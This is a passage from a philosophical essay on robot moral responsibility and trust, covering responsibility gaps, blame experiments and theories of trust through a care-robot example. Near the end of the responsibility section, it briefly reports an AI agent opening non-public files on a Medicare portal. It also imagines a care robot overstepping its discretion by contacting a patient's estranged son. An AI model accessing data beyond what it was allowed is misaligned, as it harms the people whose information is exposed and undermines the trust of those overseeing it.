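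Gogoshin argues that praise and blame also *produce* mainly good behaviour. In her example, a man promises to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to see the end of the match. His friend finds out and resents it. Breaking the promise would have been wrong even without the resentment, but the resentment gives the man another reason to keep his promises, because he wants to avoid his friends' disapproval. After enough experiences like this, he may keep his promises even when nobody would find out if he broke them. Gogoshin says that in this respect "we are programming one another". She accepts that many people go further and do what is right because it is right, which she calls moral autonomy. But she thinks they owe this to other things, such as a good upbringing, which not everyone gets.

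Gogoshin concludes that an agent is responsible if it can reliably behave as moral norms require. A robot that reliably followed the norms of its role would therefore be responsible and would belong to the moral community. She leaves it to others to find out whether anyone can build such a robot, and she doesn't claim that it would have all the rights of members who can feel.

The robot's good behaviour would be a product of design, but she does not think this disqualifies it. She cites Susan Wolf's argument that a person incapable of cruelty can still deserve praise for being kind. But Wolf's view gives her only half of what she needs, because Wolf holds that people may deserve praise for right actions they could not help, but do not deserve blame for wrong ones they could not help. On that view, the patient could properly thank the care robot for a hundred punctual rounds but might have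 no grounds for blaming it for missing one.

The main problem with the argument is that people's practices can be about motives even though people are bad at detecting them. Doctors also have to infer an illness from its symptoms, but they want to know about the illness. Patients stop resenting the nurse when they learn that somebody had locked her in. A man may feel much less grateful when he learns that his helper only wanted to impress the neighbours. If people responded only to behaviour, these discoveries would not change how they feel. Gogoshin accepts that people care about motives but says that their practices can't make the distinction well enough. That may be true, but people would still be making the distinction, even if they do it badly.

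Her standard also has an odd result for human beings. She holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity for responsibility, although others treat them as responsible. This would excuse the practised swindler, the sort of person others most want to hold responsible. It would also make a care robot that missed its rounds every week less responsible than one that missed a single round in a year. Reliability is a good reason to give an agent a job, but it seems to be the wrong test of whether the agent can answer for doing the job badly.

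Gogoshin spends more time on another objection, that blaming a robot would create a "blame vacuum". The philosopher Coleen Macnamara holds that a proper target of blame must be able to respond by feeling guilt and expressing it by making amends. A robot could apologise and offer compensation, but the patient might see this as a performance and be unable to forgive the robot. John Danaher and Dina Babushkina fear that people would use robots as scapegoats. Gogoshin replies that victims often don't get what they want from human wrongdoers either, such as people struggling with addiction or a mental disorder. She proposes "alternative accountability structures", meaning institutions that help such people make amends, or make amends for them, and that look after their victims. The same institutions could deal with harm by robots.

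A nursing home could sensibly have somebody whose job was to hear complaints about the robots, apologise and put things right. But if a person always has to do this because the robot can't, it is hard to see how the robot is doing its part in the practice of holding wrongdoers to account. Someone with an addiction, by contrast, may be unable this year to face what he has done but able to do so later, and his victims often go on hoping that he will.

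### Tigard on different ways of holding responsible

Daniel Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, thinks it is a mistake to look for a single standard of responsibility. As Gogoshin explains, Tigard borrows David Shoemaker's distinction between attributability, answerability and accountability, and argues that a machine could qualify for one without the others. Each depends on a different feature of the agent and, on Shoemaker's account, makes different responses appropriate.

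| Kind of responsibility | Feature of the agent | Typical response | What the care robot would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Character | Admiration or disdain | Stable dispositions that show what it cares about |
| Answerability | Evaluative judgements | Asking for its reasons, approving or disapproving of them | Judgements that one thing matters more than another |
| Accountability | Regard for others | Gratitude or resentment | The ability to take the patient's interests seriously, or to fail to |

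Suppose the robot considered ringing the nurse about the broken lift, decided that not disturbing her mattered more, and waited. The patient's daughter could sensibly ask it why and tell it that it had got its priorities wrong. Resentment might still be out of place if the robot could not have any regard for the patient. This would explain why people can find it natural to criticise a machine but slightly silly to be hurt by it.

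But a machine can easily have something that only resembles the required feature. A thermostat has stable dispositions, but nobody thinks it has a character. A navigation program can report that it chose a road because the other one was busy, but it has not judged that arriving early is worthwhile. If these were enough, very simple devices would be responsible in one or two of Tigard's senses. If not, he needs to explain what turns a disposition into a character and a calculation into a judgement, which is about as hard as answering the original question.

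Gogoshin objects that Shoemaker's account presents people's practices as more discriminating than they are. This is less convincing, because people quite often say that they can't be angry with somebody but think he has terrible judgement.

### Starting from the person who wants an answer

Coeckelbergh and Loh take from Levinas the view that responsibility starts with the patient's demand, not with the robot's capacities. Traditional accounts treat responsibility as a relation only in the thin sense that theft is one, since a theft needs a thief and something stolen. Coeckelbergh and Loh would put the relation first, so that whoever meets the appeal can say "I am responsible". They combine this with ideas from the sociologist Bruno Latour, who wants human beings to represent the concerns of things that cannot speak. Robots fit most easily into this combined view as things that people may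 have to answer *to*, with other people speaking for the robots.

The main objection is that being called on to respond is different from being at fault. A visitor who hears the patient asking for her tablets should fetch somebody, and so should a nurse who forgot to bring them. But only the nurse has anything to apologise for, because of what she had undertaken to do, what she knew and what she could have done. Coeckelbergh and Loh allow reasoning about such conditions only after the encounter. That is good advice for the visitor, but deciding who is to blame requires asking about those conditions.

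They also admit that an ethics of face-to-face encounters does not easily extend to large organisations or global problems. A manufacturer may have robots in hundreds of nursing homes and never meet a patient. And when a patient appeals to a robot at her bedside, we still need to know whether it can take her words as an appeal or only as an input. This again seems to be a question about the robot's capacities.

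### Experiments on blaming robots

Anyone who starts from people's practices needs to know how people judge robots, which psychologists have studied for some time. In *Do People Hold a Humanoid Robot Morally Accountable for the Harm It Causes?*, Peter Kahn and colleagues (2012) had 40 undergraduates each spend about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot controlled by hidden operators. The students played a game in which they could win 20 dollars by finding enough objects in a room. Robovie then gave each of them a wrong score and said they had not won.

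In interviews of about 50 minutes afterwards, 65 per cent of the students attributed some moral accountability to Robovie. On average they held it less accountable than they would have held a person, but more accountable than a vending machine. The group was small, and the students only imagined how they would have judged the person and the vending machine. But they believed they had lost a prize, which makes their reactions more informative than opinions about robots in general.

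Bertram Malle and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?*, compared how people judge a robot and a human in the same dilemma. The 316 participants in the two online experiments read about a runaway train that would kill several miners unless somebody diverted it to a track where it would kill one. Some were told that a repairman had to decide, and others that an advanced repair robot did. Participants expected the robot more strongly than the human to sacrifice one person for the others, and they blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing. They blamed the human more for diverting the train than for doing nothing.

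Malle and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *People's Judgments of Humans and Robots in a Classic Moral Dilemma*, which reports 13 studies with 7,670 participants. Among other things, they varied the structure of the dilemma, how much attention the story drew to the victim, and whether participants were American or Japanese. People applied broadly similar norms to humans and robots, so the earlier difference in expectations did not hold generally. But they again consistently blamed a robot more than a human for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. Malle and colleagues suggest that people blame the human less because they sympathise with someone facing an impossible decision, and that they do not extend this sympathy to a robot. The evidence for this explanation was mixed.

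These studies suggest that people do sometimes blame robots, and not only as a figure of speech. Participants' judgements depended on what the robot chose, as blame usually does. But when participants rated a robot's blame on a scale, they may have been thinking of what caused the deaths, or of the programmers. The stories also describe the robot as deciding, and philosophers dispute whether robots can.

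On a response-independent view, such results would be evidence that robots deserve blame only if people could tell which robots have the necessary capacities, and the participants had little basis for judging this. The students who blamed Robovie didn't know that people were controlling it, so at least some of their blame was misdirected. Oimann and Tollon note that a response-dependent theorist can make more use of such data, by working out from them the rules by which people apply the concept of responsibility. The theorist would still have to show that the blame was fitting.

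If Malle and colleagues' explanation is correct, people blame the robot more than the repairman because they don't imagine it struggling with the decision. This is odd, since an agent that can't struggle with a decision to let people die would seem to be a less fitting target for resentment than the repairman. The participants may have felt something closer to annoyance at a tool that fails at the one thing it is for. It would be more revealing to tell participants how the robot worked, or give it a good excuse, and see whether they changed their minds as they do about people.

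### Who answers if the robot can't?

Sparrow's three-part argument implies that nobody may be responsible for what some machines do. Andreas Matthias (2004) named this problem the *responsibility gap*. Oimann and Tollon quote him as saying that, for a growing class of machine actions, "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to assume responsibility for them. A machine that learns may do things that its makers neither intended nor could have foreseen. If it causes harm and is not responsible either, there is nobody to hold responsible. Danaher adds that people will often want to punish somebody even when there is no suitable person to punish, and calls this a *retribution gap*.

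Oimann and Tollon looked at seven authors in this debate and found that belief in a responsibility gap went together with a response-independent view of responsibility. Those who held a response-dependent view, on which responsibility depends on people's practices, did not believe in gaps. But a response-dependent view seems compatible with a gap. If the patient's resentment does not fit the robot, and every human involved took all reasonable care, then her resentment has no fitting target on either kind of theory.

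The missed tablets are probably not such a case. The engineers did not foresee that this lift would break down that evening, but lifts do break down, and somebody should have asked what the robot would do when one did. Nyholm (2017) argues more generally in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that a man who uses a dangerous device he knows to run on a randomising algorithm can't excuse himself by saying he couldn't predict or control it. According to Nyholm, a machine threatens to create a gap only if it is also an agent that acts independently of humans.

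Nyholm argues that present machines are not independent in this way. A self-driving car pursues goals and keeps to the traffic rules, but people set these goals, and somebody can take over, stop the car or change its software. Nyholm also thinks a responsible agent must be able to discuss criticism and defend or change what it does in response, which the car can't do. He compares the car to a child who rakes leaves on a parent's instructions while the parent watches. The child does most of the work, but the two are collaborating, and the parent is in charge. Similarly, if an adult robs a bank with a child who holds the gun, the adult is responsible.

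It is not always clear who is in charge of a robot, as two accidents in 2016 show. In February, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California. Google accepted some responsibility and promised to improve the software. In May, a man died when his Tesla, in autopilot mode, collided with a truck that its sensors had not detected. Tesla said that the customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm suggests asking who is supervising the vehicle, who can start or stop it, whose driving preferences it follows, who can best observe it, and who understands roughly how it works. He adds that ownership and people's roles matter. The answers may point to different people. In the nursing home, the manager can take the robot out of service, the manufacturer can change its program, and the nurse is most likely to notice that it is late.

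These questions are useful, but they can make people seem to have more control than they do. A driver may be able to intervene but not notice in time that she needs to. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, whom Nyholm discusses, argue that if accidents are rare enough, it is unfair to expect people in automated cars to be constantly attentive. They propose that all users share the costs through a tax or compulsory insurance, because whose car hits somebody is mostly a matter of luck. This would compensate victims but would not identify anyone to blame, so it would not close Danaher's retribution gap. Nyholm accepts that real gaps could appear if people lost control of advanced robots.

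The word "collaboration" may also suggest too much of a partnership. The car doesn't share its passenger's interest in getting to the shops. Köhler looks for the source of human responsibility in the use of certain agents as instruments, which seems closer to what happens when a nursing home sends a robot on its rounds. It also helps explain why people remain responsible, since those who use something for their own purposes normally have to answer for the risks, however cleverly it behaves.

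Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for what an autonomous machine does, even if she could not otherwise be held responsible for it. They call this "blank check" responsibility. A parent who offers to pay for a window her son broke does something similar. Her offer does not make her to blame for the window, but the neighbours now know whom to talk to. A general who accepted such responsibility would also have a strong motive to choose carefully which machines to send out.

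A recent case shows the uses and limits of this kind of arrangement. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal, and in October a company executive answered for it at a parliamentary hearing. (The agent was a program, not a robot by Loh's definition, but this hardly matters here.) An executive can explain a company's decisions and promise to change them even if they neither opened the files nor told the agent to. Whether any particular person at the company deserves blame depends on what that person knew and could have prevented.

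### Road traffic as a responsibility network

In *Responsibility and Robot Ethics*, Loh also rejects the idea that people could assign responsibility without identifying any subject. A responsibility network, such as the one Loh describes for self-driving cars, contains several responsibilities, and the same party can hold different positions in it. A car company may be the subject of one responsibility and the authority for another, for example when its engineers must explain a fault to it.

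Loh's main example is road traffic, where the network extends beyond drivers and carmakers to pedestrians, driving instructors and lawyers. None of them can be responsible for road traffic as a whole, because it is far too large and complex. So Loh divides it into smaller objects of responsibility, such as getting people safely and quickly from one place to another, designing pleasant roads, and preparing young people to take part in traffic. Each of them needs its own authority, addressee and norms. Loh does not fill these in, but one could do it like this:

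| Object | Possible subjects | Authority | Addressee | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting from A to B safely | Drivers, owners, manufacturers, programmers | Courts, regulators | Passengers, pedestrians | Traffic law, product safety law, moral duties of care |
| Designing pleasant roads and pavements | Planners, architects | The town council | Residents and road users | Aesthetic standards |
| Preparing young people for traffic | Parents, driving instructors | Examiners, one's own conscience | Learners and those they might endanger | Teaching standards, moral norms |

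If an automated car hits a pedestrian at a crossing, investigators can use the first row as a list of people to question. The programmers may have to explain why the car did not recognise the pedestrian, and the owner why he had not installed an update. Both explanations are addressed to the pedestrian, though the court is the authority. A different authority might ask the town council why the crossing was so badly lit.

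Loh excludes the car as a subject of responsibility because its capacities are weak and because several human beings are better qualified. The second reason is surprising, since Loh holds that responsibility comes in degrees. On that view, the presence of better-qualified people might make the car's share small, but not zero. A child keeps her small share of the blame for a broken vase even if her father was in the room. Loh should probably say that the car lacks even the minimum that a subject needs. Loh does allow that a future robot might reduce its makers' responsibility, as a nearly grown-up child can reduce its parents', but not remove it entirely.

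Networks also have a practical danger, because everyone on a long list of responsible people can blame the others, and the pedestrian may get only partial explanations and no apology. Loh's scheme helps to establish who had which task, but not how much blame each person deserves for neglecting it.

### Could a person and a robot be responsible together?

Some philosophers think a human and a machine can form a *hybrid agent*, a kind of team that is itself responsible. F. Allan Hanson, whom Loh discusses, imagines two people who set out to kill someone. One chases the victim into the street, where a car runs her over. The murder could not have happened this way without the car, so Hanson attributes responsibility to the whole combination of people and car. He doesn't think the car is responsible by itself, and he requires at least one human member, because only humans have the will needed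 to form an intention. Loh objects that this brings back the individual capacities Hanson wanted to do without.

Christian Neuhäuser suggests that the artificial members of a hybrid agent would carry some of its responsibility. Hakli and Mäkelä reject this because they hold that only moral agents can bear even partial responsibility.

There are at least three arguments for giving a machine a share of responsibility, and none of them works well. One is that capacities such as autonomy come in degrees, so a machine with a little autonomy should have a little responsibility. But even if a capacity comes in degrees, responsibility may require a minimum level of it. Height comes in degrees too, yet a fairground ride may have a minimum height, and a child just below it cannot ride at all. This is a problem for Loh's view that others should assign responsibility in proportion to an agent's capacities,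 unless there is a reason to think that responsibility has no threshold.

Another argument is that if people are not fully responsible for a harm, the machine must be responsible for the rest. This assumes that the shares of responsibility always add up to a whole, but some harms are partly bad luck. Hanson gives a third argument, that the machine is responsible because it made the action possible. But a road can also make an action possible, and nobody wants to blame the road.

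Hakli and Mäkelä's claim about the robot's share therefore seems right if robots can't be moral agents, but the team as a whole may still be responsible. Philosophers have long discussed cases in which no single member of a group could foresee a harm, and some of them hold the group responsible. Suppose the nurse didn't know that the lift was broken, and the robot had this information but couldn't judge that a missed dose was an emergency. Together they had what was needed to prevent the harm, but nobody had arranged for the robot to alert her. The patient could reasonably complain to the nursing home, which put them to work together and could have made that arrangement. The home would owe the patient an answer even if the nurse had done nothing wrong and the robot was incapable of wrongdoing.

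## Reliability, trust and trustworthiness in robots

When the patient told the nurse not to bother because the robot was coming, she was relying on the robot, because she acted on the expectation that it would bring her tablets. It is less clear that she *trusted* it. Loh counts trust and reliability among what a responsible agent needs, while many philosophers think that only a responsible agent is a proper object of trust. If both are right, it is hard to see how a robot could acquire either trust or responsibility first.

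### Relying and trusting

Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), complained that the great moral philosophers had said surprisingly little about trust, apart from trust in God, governments and contracts. She distinguishes trust from reliance with the example of Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but not let down, let alone betrayed. People can also rely on someone they no longer trust. After poisoned food turns up in a shop, customers may keep buying there because they expect the new security guards to frighten off poisoners.

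For Baier, to trust someone is to rely on her good will towards you. You let her get close enough to something you value that she could harm it, and you are confident that she won't. Baier treats trust as a three-place relation, in which *A* trusts *B* with a valued thing *C*. A patient, for example, might trust a nurse with her health. *Trust as a Solution to Human Vulnerability* applies a similar idea to care robots: someone who needs help getting out of bed gains new possibilities by trusting a machine, but the machine can then fail her in new ways.

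The trusted person usually has some discretion over how to look after what she has been given. A reader of Baier's paper objected that a child sent to post a letter at the corner has none. Baier answered that surprises happen, and that on Inauguration Day in Washington the mailboxes were sealed for security. A child who finds the box sealed has to decide whether to look for another one or bring the letter home, and his parents trust him to do something sensible. The care robot was in much the same position when the lift broke, and it just waited.

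Discretion also has limits. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting. He means well, but he acts in an untrustworthy way because nobody entrusted him with the decoration. A care robot that noticed a patient was lonely and rang her estranged son would make the same kind of mistake. So good will is not enough for trustworthiness, even on Baier's theory, which makes it central.

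### Reliable machines and trustworthy nurses

Reliability is relative to stated conditions, and a single overall figure can hide this. Suppose the care robot has brought the tablets on time on 297 of the last 300 evenings, and the lift was out of order on the other three. The robot has succeeded 99 per cent of the time overall, but never when the lift was broken. Three failures would normally be too few to generalise from, but a technician who had read the program would expect the robot to fail again the next time the lift broke.

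The technician could program the robot to ring the nurse whenever its route is blocked. This would make the robot more reliable, and the patient would be right to rely on it more. But it wouldn't obviously make the robot trustworthy, just as a better thermostat makes a kettle more reliable but not trustworthy.

People, too, can be reliable without being trustworthy. A swindler may repay small loans punctually for years so that somebody will eventually lend him a large sum. His repayment record is perfect, but he is untrustworthy the whole time. If the lender discovers the plan before making the large loan, he can feel betrayed even though he has lost no money.

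A trustworthy person can also fail. Suppose the nurse is on her way with the tablets when another patient's heart stops, and she stays with him until the doctor comes. The tablets are an hour late, but the patient was not wrong to trust her. Even without such an excuse, a nurse may forget a dose once and still be trustworthy. If she forgot one every week, the patient would have good reason to stop trusting her with medicine, however kind she was, because being trustworthy in some matter requires competence in it.

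### Testing the theories on the care robot

*Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) uses two examples to illustrate the difference between trust and reliance. Stan, a thief, has noticed that a wealthy homeowner, Jane, leaves at nine every Monday and comes back at seven, and he relies on her to do so next Monday while he burgles her house. Brendan, who has a painful chronic illness, goes to Dr Smith, who has supported him for fifteen years. Brendan trusts Dr Smith, but it would be odd to say that Stan trusts Jane.

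The political theorist Russell Hardin explains cases like this with what he calls *encapsulated interest*. You trust somebody if you expect her to act in a certain way because she takes your interests into account, and does so because they are yours. Jane isn't considering Stan's interests at all. Hardin says he would not trust "a fully programmed automaton" even if it tried to discover and serve his interests, although he might rely on it heavily.

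It isn't obvious why such an automaton can't be trusted, since it does take the truster's interests into account. Presumably Hardin thinks it has no interests of its own for the truster's to be part of. A nurse wants to keep her job and the patient's good opinion, so she has something to lose by neglecting the patient, whereas a care robot does not. A robot that wanted to keep the medicine round might be different. The nursing home also has interests, one of which is that the patient shouldn't move out or complain to her daughter. On Hardin's theory, then, the patient could trust the home while only relying on its robot, but she has less reason to trust the home if she has nowhere else to go.

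Karen Jones's theory is closer to Baier's. As Hatherley quotes her, trusting someone involves optimism about their goodwill and a confident expectation that they will be "directly and favorably moved" by the thought that you are counting on them. This account fits the nursing home case well. The patient made herself more dependent on the robot by sending the nurse away. A good nurse in the robot's place would have treated that as an extra reason to come, but the robot may not even have registered it.

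Goodwill theories of trust face two kinds of counterexample. Richard Holton pointed out that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. A patient can also trust a surgeon who dislikes her but takes his duties seriously. If that is right, a robot's lack of warm feelings towards patients would not rule out trusting it, though it would still need something that worked like taking its duties seriously.

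Jones has since defined trustworthiness without mentioning goodwill. According to the definition quoted in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative* (Donati, 2024), you are trustworthy to somebody in a certain domain if you are competent in it and would take her counting on you as a compelling reason to do what she is counting on you for. You must therefore be able to recognise that she is counting on you, and roughly for what. This standard is more promising for robots, but whether a robot could meet it depends on whether states that merely work like beliefs and desires allow an agent to act for a reason, as Semler thinks they do.

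In *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994), Holton says that to trust someone is to rely on her and to be ready to feel betrayed if she lets you down, or grateful if she doesn't. He connects this readiness with the attitudes Strawson described. On this theory, the patient trusted the robot if she was ready to feel betrayed by it, whatever the robot was like inside. This easily explains how people can trust robots but leaves open whether they should.

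*Ethics of AI in Medicine* also links trust to a readiness to feel betrayed, but adds that trust seems to require accountability. It treats talk of trusting an AI tool as a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it. That is plausible for a doctor who says she trusts her laptop, but less so for the patient, who may know nothing about the designers and feel hurt that the robot didn't come. Even if she is mistaken about the robot, she means it literally when she says she trusted it.

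In *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), Katherine Hawley argues that trusting someone to do something means believing she has a commitment to do it and relying on her to meet that commitment. If you ask a friend to look after a vase and she carelessly breaks it, you can demand an apology, but it makes no sense to demand one from a shelf that collapses under the vase. The theory explains why Kant didn't betray his neighbours, since he had never committed to helping them tell the time. It also explains distrust, which involves thinking that someone has a commitment but not relying on her to meet it, so nobody distrusts a shelf in this sense, even when it is obviously about to fall.

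On Hawley's theory, whether the patient could properly trust the robot depends on whether it committed itself when it said "I will bring your tablets at eight", not on whether it felt anything for her. Whether it committed itself depends in turn on what it takes for a promise to bind. A robot might therefore be a proper object of trust on Hawley's theory but not on Baier's. A machine that cared about the patient but had never undertaken to do anything for her might satisfy only Baier's.

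### The argument that people can only rely on AI

Hatherley holds that people can rely on AI systems but can't properly trust them, on any familiar theory of trust. One of his two reasons is that trust requires the trusted party to be motivated by goodwill or concern for the truster's interests, and AI systems have no motives. He compares trusting an AI to trusting the sun to rise in the east.

His other reason is that trust can create obligations. When Brendan trusts Dr Smith to treat him, he thinks she *ought* to, and his trust gives her a responsibility towards him. Hatherley allows exceptions. A dermatologist doesn't become obliged to take out a friend's wisdom teeth just because the friend trusts her to do it. But he argues that an AI system can never take on such an obligation, because it is not a fitting target for blame. If a system misdiagnosed a patient and he died, people would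 blame its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital.

Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) reaches the same conclusion by sorting theories of trust into three kinds. *Affective* theories require the trusted party to have emotions, and *normative* theories require that others can hold it responsible. AI systems meet neither requirement. They do satisfy *rational* theories, which define trust as roughly a well-founded expectation of performance, but Ryan argues that these describe reliance and not trust. Both writers criticise the European Commission's expert group on AI for adopting "trustworthy AI" as a goal, and Hatherley would prefer "reliable AI".

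The argument from motives is stronger for some machines than for others. A program that only classifies images of retinas doesn't seem to want anything, so the comparison with the sun is fair. A care robot that pursues goals, changes its route and asks for help has at least something that works like a motive. Hatherley could reply that this is the wrong kind of motive, but that is a different claim from saying the robot has none, and he would need to say what the right kind requires.

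The argument from obligations has a different weakness. It starts from the judgement that blaming an AI system would be misguided, which was reasonable for the diagnostic systems of 2020. But anyone wondering whether a more capable robot could be responsible has not yet accepted that judgement, so the argument can't help them decide.

Other critics rely on stronger premises. Joanna Bryson, whom Donati quotes, says that trust is a relationship between peers, and that nobody can be a peer of a mere set of techniques for developing software. But patients trust surgeons and small children trust their parents, and these are hardly relationships between peers. Fabio Fossa argues that people delegate tasks to one another with moral expectations because a person can choose between competing goals. A machine made for a purpose can't, so when it fails it has malfunctioned rather than betrayed anybody.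 This is close to Johnson's objection that a computer's purposes always come from people, and both objections would be weaker if a robot could revise its goals.

Hatherley's practical worry doesn't depend on whether all of this is right. If an AI system becomes more accurate than doctors, doctors ought to defer to it. Patients would then rely on a machine for judgements they used to trust a person to make, and might lose something valuable. Perhaps they would not lose all of it, since Brendan could still trust Dr Smith to know when the system was likely to be wrong, and to be honest with him when she didn't know.

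### A thinner kind of trustworthiness

Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp (2023) argue that trustworthiness is a disposition to fulfil one's obligations and doesn't require anything like a human character. On their theory, a machine's obligations come from its functions. As *Beyond the algorithm* explains, a machine can have a *design function*, which comes from what its designers intended, and an *etiological function*, which comes from a history of successful performance. Goodwill can make an agent more trustworthy but isn't necessary.

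What a machine must do to be trustworthy therefore depends on what it is for. Donati gives the examples of a credit-scoring system, which may need to explain itself because people want to know why they were refused a mortgage, and a diagnostic system, which may not need to if patients couldn't understand the explanation. Whether the care robot was trustworthy depends on how we describe its function. If its function was to carry tablets along a certain route, it did nothing wrong by stopping when the route was blocked, but if it was meant to make sure patients got their medicine, it should have called somebody.

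*Trustworthy AI*, a reply to commentators on this theory, appeals to ordinary speech. People say they trust their own car because it is nearly new and well maintained, and distrust the neighbour's because it is old and hasn't passed a safety test in years. If a theory implies that nobody can trust a car, it has to explain why so many people mistakenly say they do.

But people also say they don't trust the ice on a pond, and nobody concludes that ice could be trustworthy in the way a nurse can. Ordinary speech shows that the word "trust" has a weak sense, which hardly anyone denies. "Obligation" has a weak sense too. A kettle ought to boil water in roughly the way a heart ought to pump blood, and if it doesn't, it has malfunctioned but hasn't wronged anybody. Simion and Kelp's theory gives regulators a sensible meaning for "trustworthy AI", but a machine could be trustworthy in this sense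 without being capable of betraying a patient.

Donati looks for a position between these views. Giacomo Zanotti and colleagues, whose account Donati prefers to Simion and Kelp's, think that trust between humans and trust in AI are distinct notions with a common core. Both are based on reliability, both have an ethical side (including fairness and transparency in the case of AI), and both give people some assurance where they are vulnerable. Donati adds that a driverless car may have to choose between its passengers and a pedestrian, and that a bad choice is different from a bookshelf giving way. Donati concludes that trust comes on a spectrum, with sophisticated artificial agents somewhere between human beings and inanimate objects.

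Donati's case rests partly on how much harm these machines can do compared with, say, a thermostat. The amount of harm can't be what matters, because a collapsing bridge can kill hundreds of people and none of the survivors will feel betrayed by it. Donati anticipates a similar objection about landmines and answers it better, by pointing out that an autonomous weapon, unlike a landmine, assesses the situation before it acts. This returns to Baier's point about discretion. Someone who depends on a machine with discretion is exposed to its bad judgement as well as its breakdowns, which is a good reason to think "reliance" too crude a word for her position. But this exposure isn't enough for betrayal. A chess player can depend on a program's judgement of a position, lose the game because of it, and have no reason to feel that the program betrayed him.

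### Trust that grows out of living together

Some philosophers of technology, influenced by phenomenology, think that trust usually comes before assessment, not after it as the theories above can suggest. On their *social* account, people mostly trust others already because they share a life with them, and they start to assess one another only when something has gone wrong. Baier similarly observes that we notice trust as we notice air, only when it becomes scarce or polluted. A robot that talks and moves in familiar ways can become part of this shared life as a "quasi-other". After a few months of evening rounds, the patient may trust it without ever having considered whether to. How easily this happens may depend on her culture.

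The social account probably describes how people come to trust more accurately than the picture of the careful inspector does. But the patient could come to trust a charming thief on the night staff in the same way. Defenders of the social account can reply that appearances are a normal part of social life, and that people who pretend to be better than they are sometimes become better as a result. People can change this way because they get into the habit of what they pretend. But a robot that says "I was worried about you" every evening won't start to worry unless something else about it changes.

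### Trusting the whole arrangement

Llorca Albareda, Liedo and Martínez-López (2025), in *Trusting the (un)trustworthy?*, write specifically about social robots in care. They distinguish three levels of trust: rational, motivational, and personal or intimate. They think care robots are trustworthy at the rational level and, in a thin sense, at the motivational one, but that nobody can have an intimate relationship with them. Some care, especially for highly dependent people, requires intimate trust. For other cases, they propose the idea of *sociotechnical trust*, which people place in a team of humans and robots.

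This fits the missed tablets rather well. The patient depended on an arrangement that included the robot, the nurse, the pharmacy's computer, a technician and a manager. She relied on the robot to come, but she may also have trusted the home to have thought about what would happen if it couldn't. If so, she can appropriately feel betrayed by the home, even if not by the robot. Two other proposals also look beyond the robot itself. *The Social Triad Model* treats people's trust as depending partly on whoever deploys the robot. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) draws on the African philosophy of Ubuntu, which emphasises that people are who they are through their relationships, and treats trust in AI as trust in relationships that AI mediates.

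It is harder to say whether the robot *itself* is an object of trust in such a team. If replacing it with a pneumatic tube that delivers tablets to the bedside would leave the patient's trust in the home unchanged, then the robot contributed only its reliability, and "trust in the team" was trust in the people plus reliance on a machine. The robot would contribute more if it sometimes noticed that a patient was unwell and decided to fetch somebody. Even then, the home would have to answer for giving it that discretion.

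### The circle between trust and responsibility

Hatherley's point about obligations, combined with the idea that trust involves a readiness to feel betrayed, suggests this argument:

1. It is apt to trust an agent only if betrayal would be a fitting response to its letting you down.
2. Betrayal is a fitting response only to an agent that can be morally responsible.
3. Therefore, it is apt to trust a robot only if the robot can be morally responsible.

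Loh's list of capacities suggests another, if we take "trust and reliability" to mean that a responsible agent must be capable of being trustworthy:

1. An agent can be morally responsible only if it has the capacities involved in promise, trust and reliability.
2. An agent has these capacities only if it can be trustworthy.
3. An agent can be trustworthy only if it could be apt to trust it.
4. Therefore, a robot can be morally responsible only if it could be apt to trust it.

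The two conclusions are compatible. Together they imply that a robot could be a proper object of trust if and only if it could be responsible. Each condition can require the other, just as nobody can sell a house unless somebody buys it, and vice versa.

Arguments about robots become circular when people use responsibility to prove trustworthiness and trustworthiness to prove responsibility. Suppose a critic says that robots aren't responsible because they can't be trustworthy, and that they can't be trustworthy because it makes no sense to feel betrayed by something that isn't responsible. He has assumed what he was trying to prove. So has an enthusiast who says that a robot deserves trust because it is responsible, and is responsible because it deserves trust. This is also a problem for engineers, who can't tell from such arguments what to build first.

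There are several ways out:

- We could reject the claim that apt trust requires fitting betrayal. Simion and Kelp would do this, and so might Hardin, whose theory is about interests and expectations. The price is a thinner notion of trust, which on Simion and Kelp's version even a kettle might satisfy.
- We could say that betrayal can be fitting even when the other party isn't responsible. This is not very attractive. An owner whose old dog suddenly bites her may feel betrayed, but she will probably admit that the feeling doesn't fit the dog.
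- We could drop promise, trust and reliability from the requirements for responsibility. Himma's four abilities and Semler's account of moral agency don't include them. Loh would then lose the most distinctive part of the account.
- We could read Loh differently. If a responsible agent only has to be good at deciding whom to trust, it doesn't have to be a proper object of trust itself, and the circle disappears. If it has to be able to bind itself, the circle may come back, depending on whether an agent can bind itself without already being answerable.
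- We could explain both trustworthiness and responsibility by something more basic that doesn't presuppose either.
- We could accept that the two depend on each other and say that they develop together, as they seem to in children whose parents trust them with small things before they are fully responsible.

For anyone who wants to know about a particular robot, the most useful of these approaches seems to be explaining both trustworthiness and responsibility by something more basic. Jones's later definition offers a candidate, because it mentions neither betrayal nor responsibility. It requires the agent to recognise that somebody is counting on it and to treat this as a compelling reason. An agent that can do this has a good part of what it needs to be trustworthy. It also has part of what it needs to answer for a failure, since it can understand why the patient in particular is entitled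 to ask for an answer.

Engineers could partly test whether a robot responds to the fact that a patient is counting on it by varying what the robot knows. In one run, a nurse is on the ward with spare tablets, and in another the patient has sent her away. A robot that called for help sooner in the second run would be responding to the patient's reliance on it, provided the engineers could rule out that it was following a line of code about absent nurses. They could check this by trying situations that nobody had planned for. Passing wouldn't prove that the robot was responsible, and it wouldn't satisfy philosophers who think that a reason must be felt. But engineers could run the test without assuming that the robot was trustworthy or responsible.

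### How readily people trust robots

People entrust themselves to robots, whatever philosophers conclude about apt trust. *Overtrusting robots* notes that human-like robots invite trust in a way that a robotic arm in a car factory doesn't.

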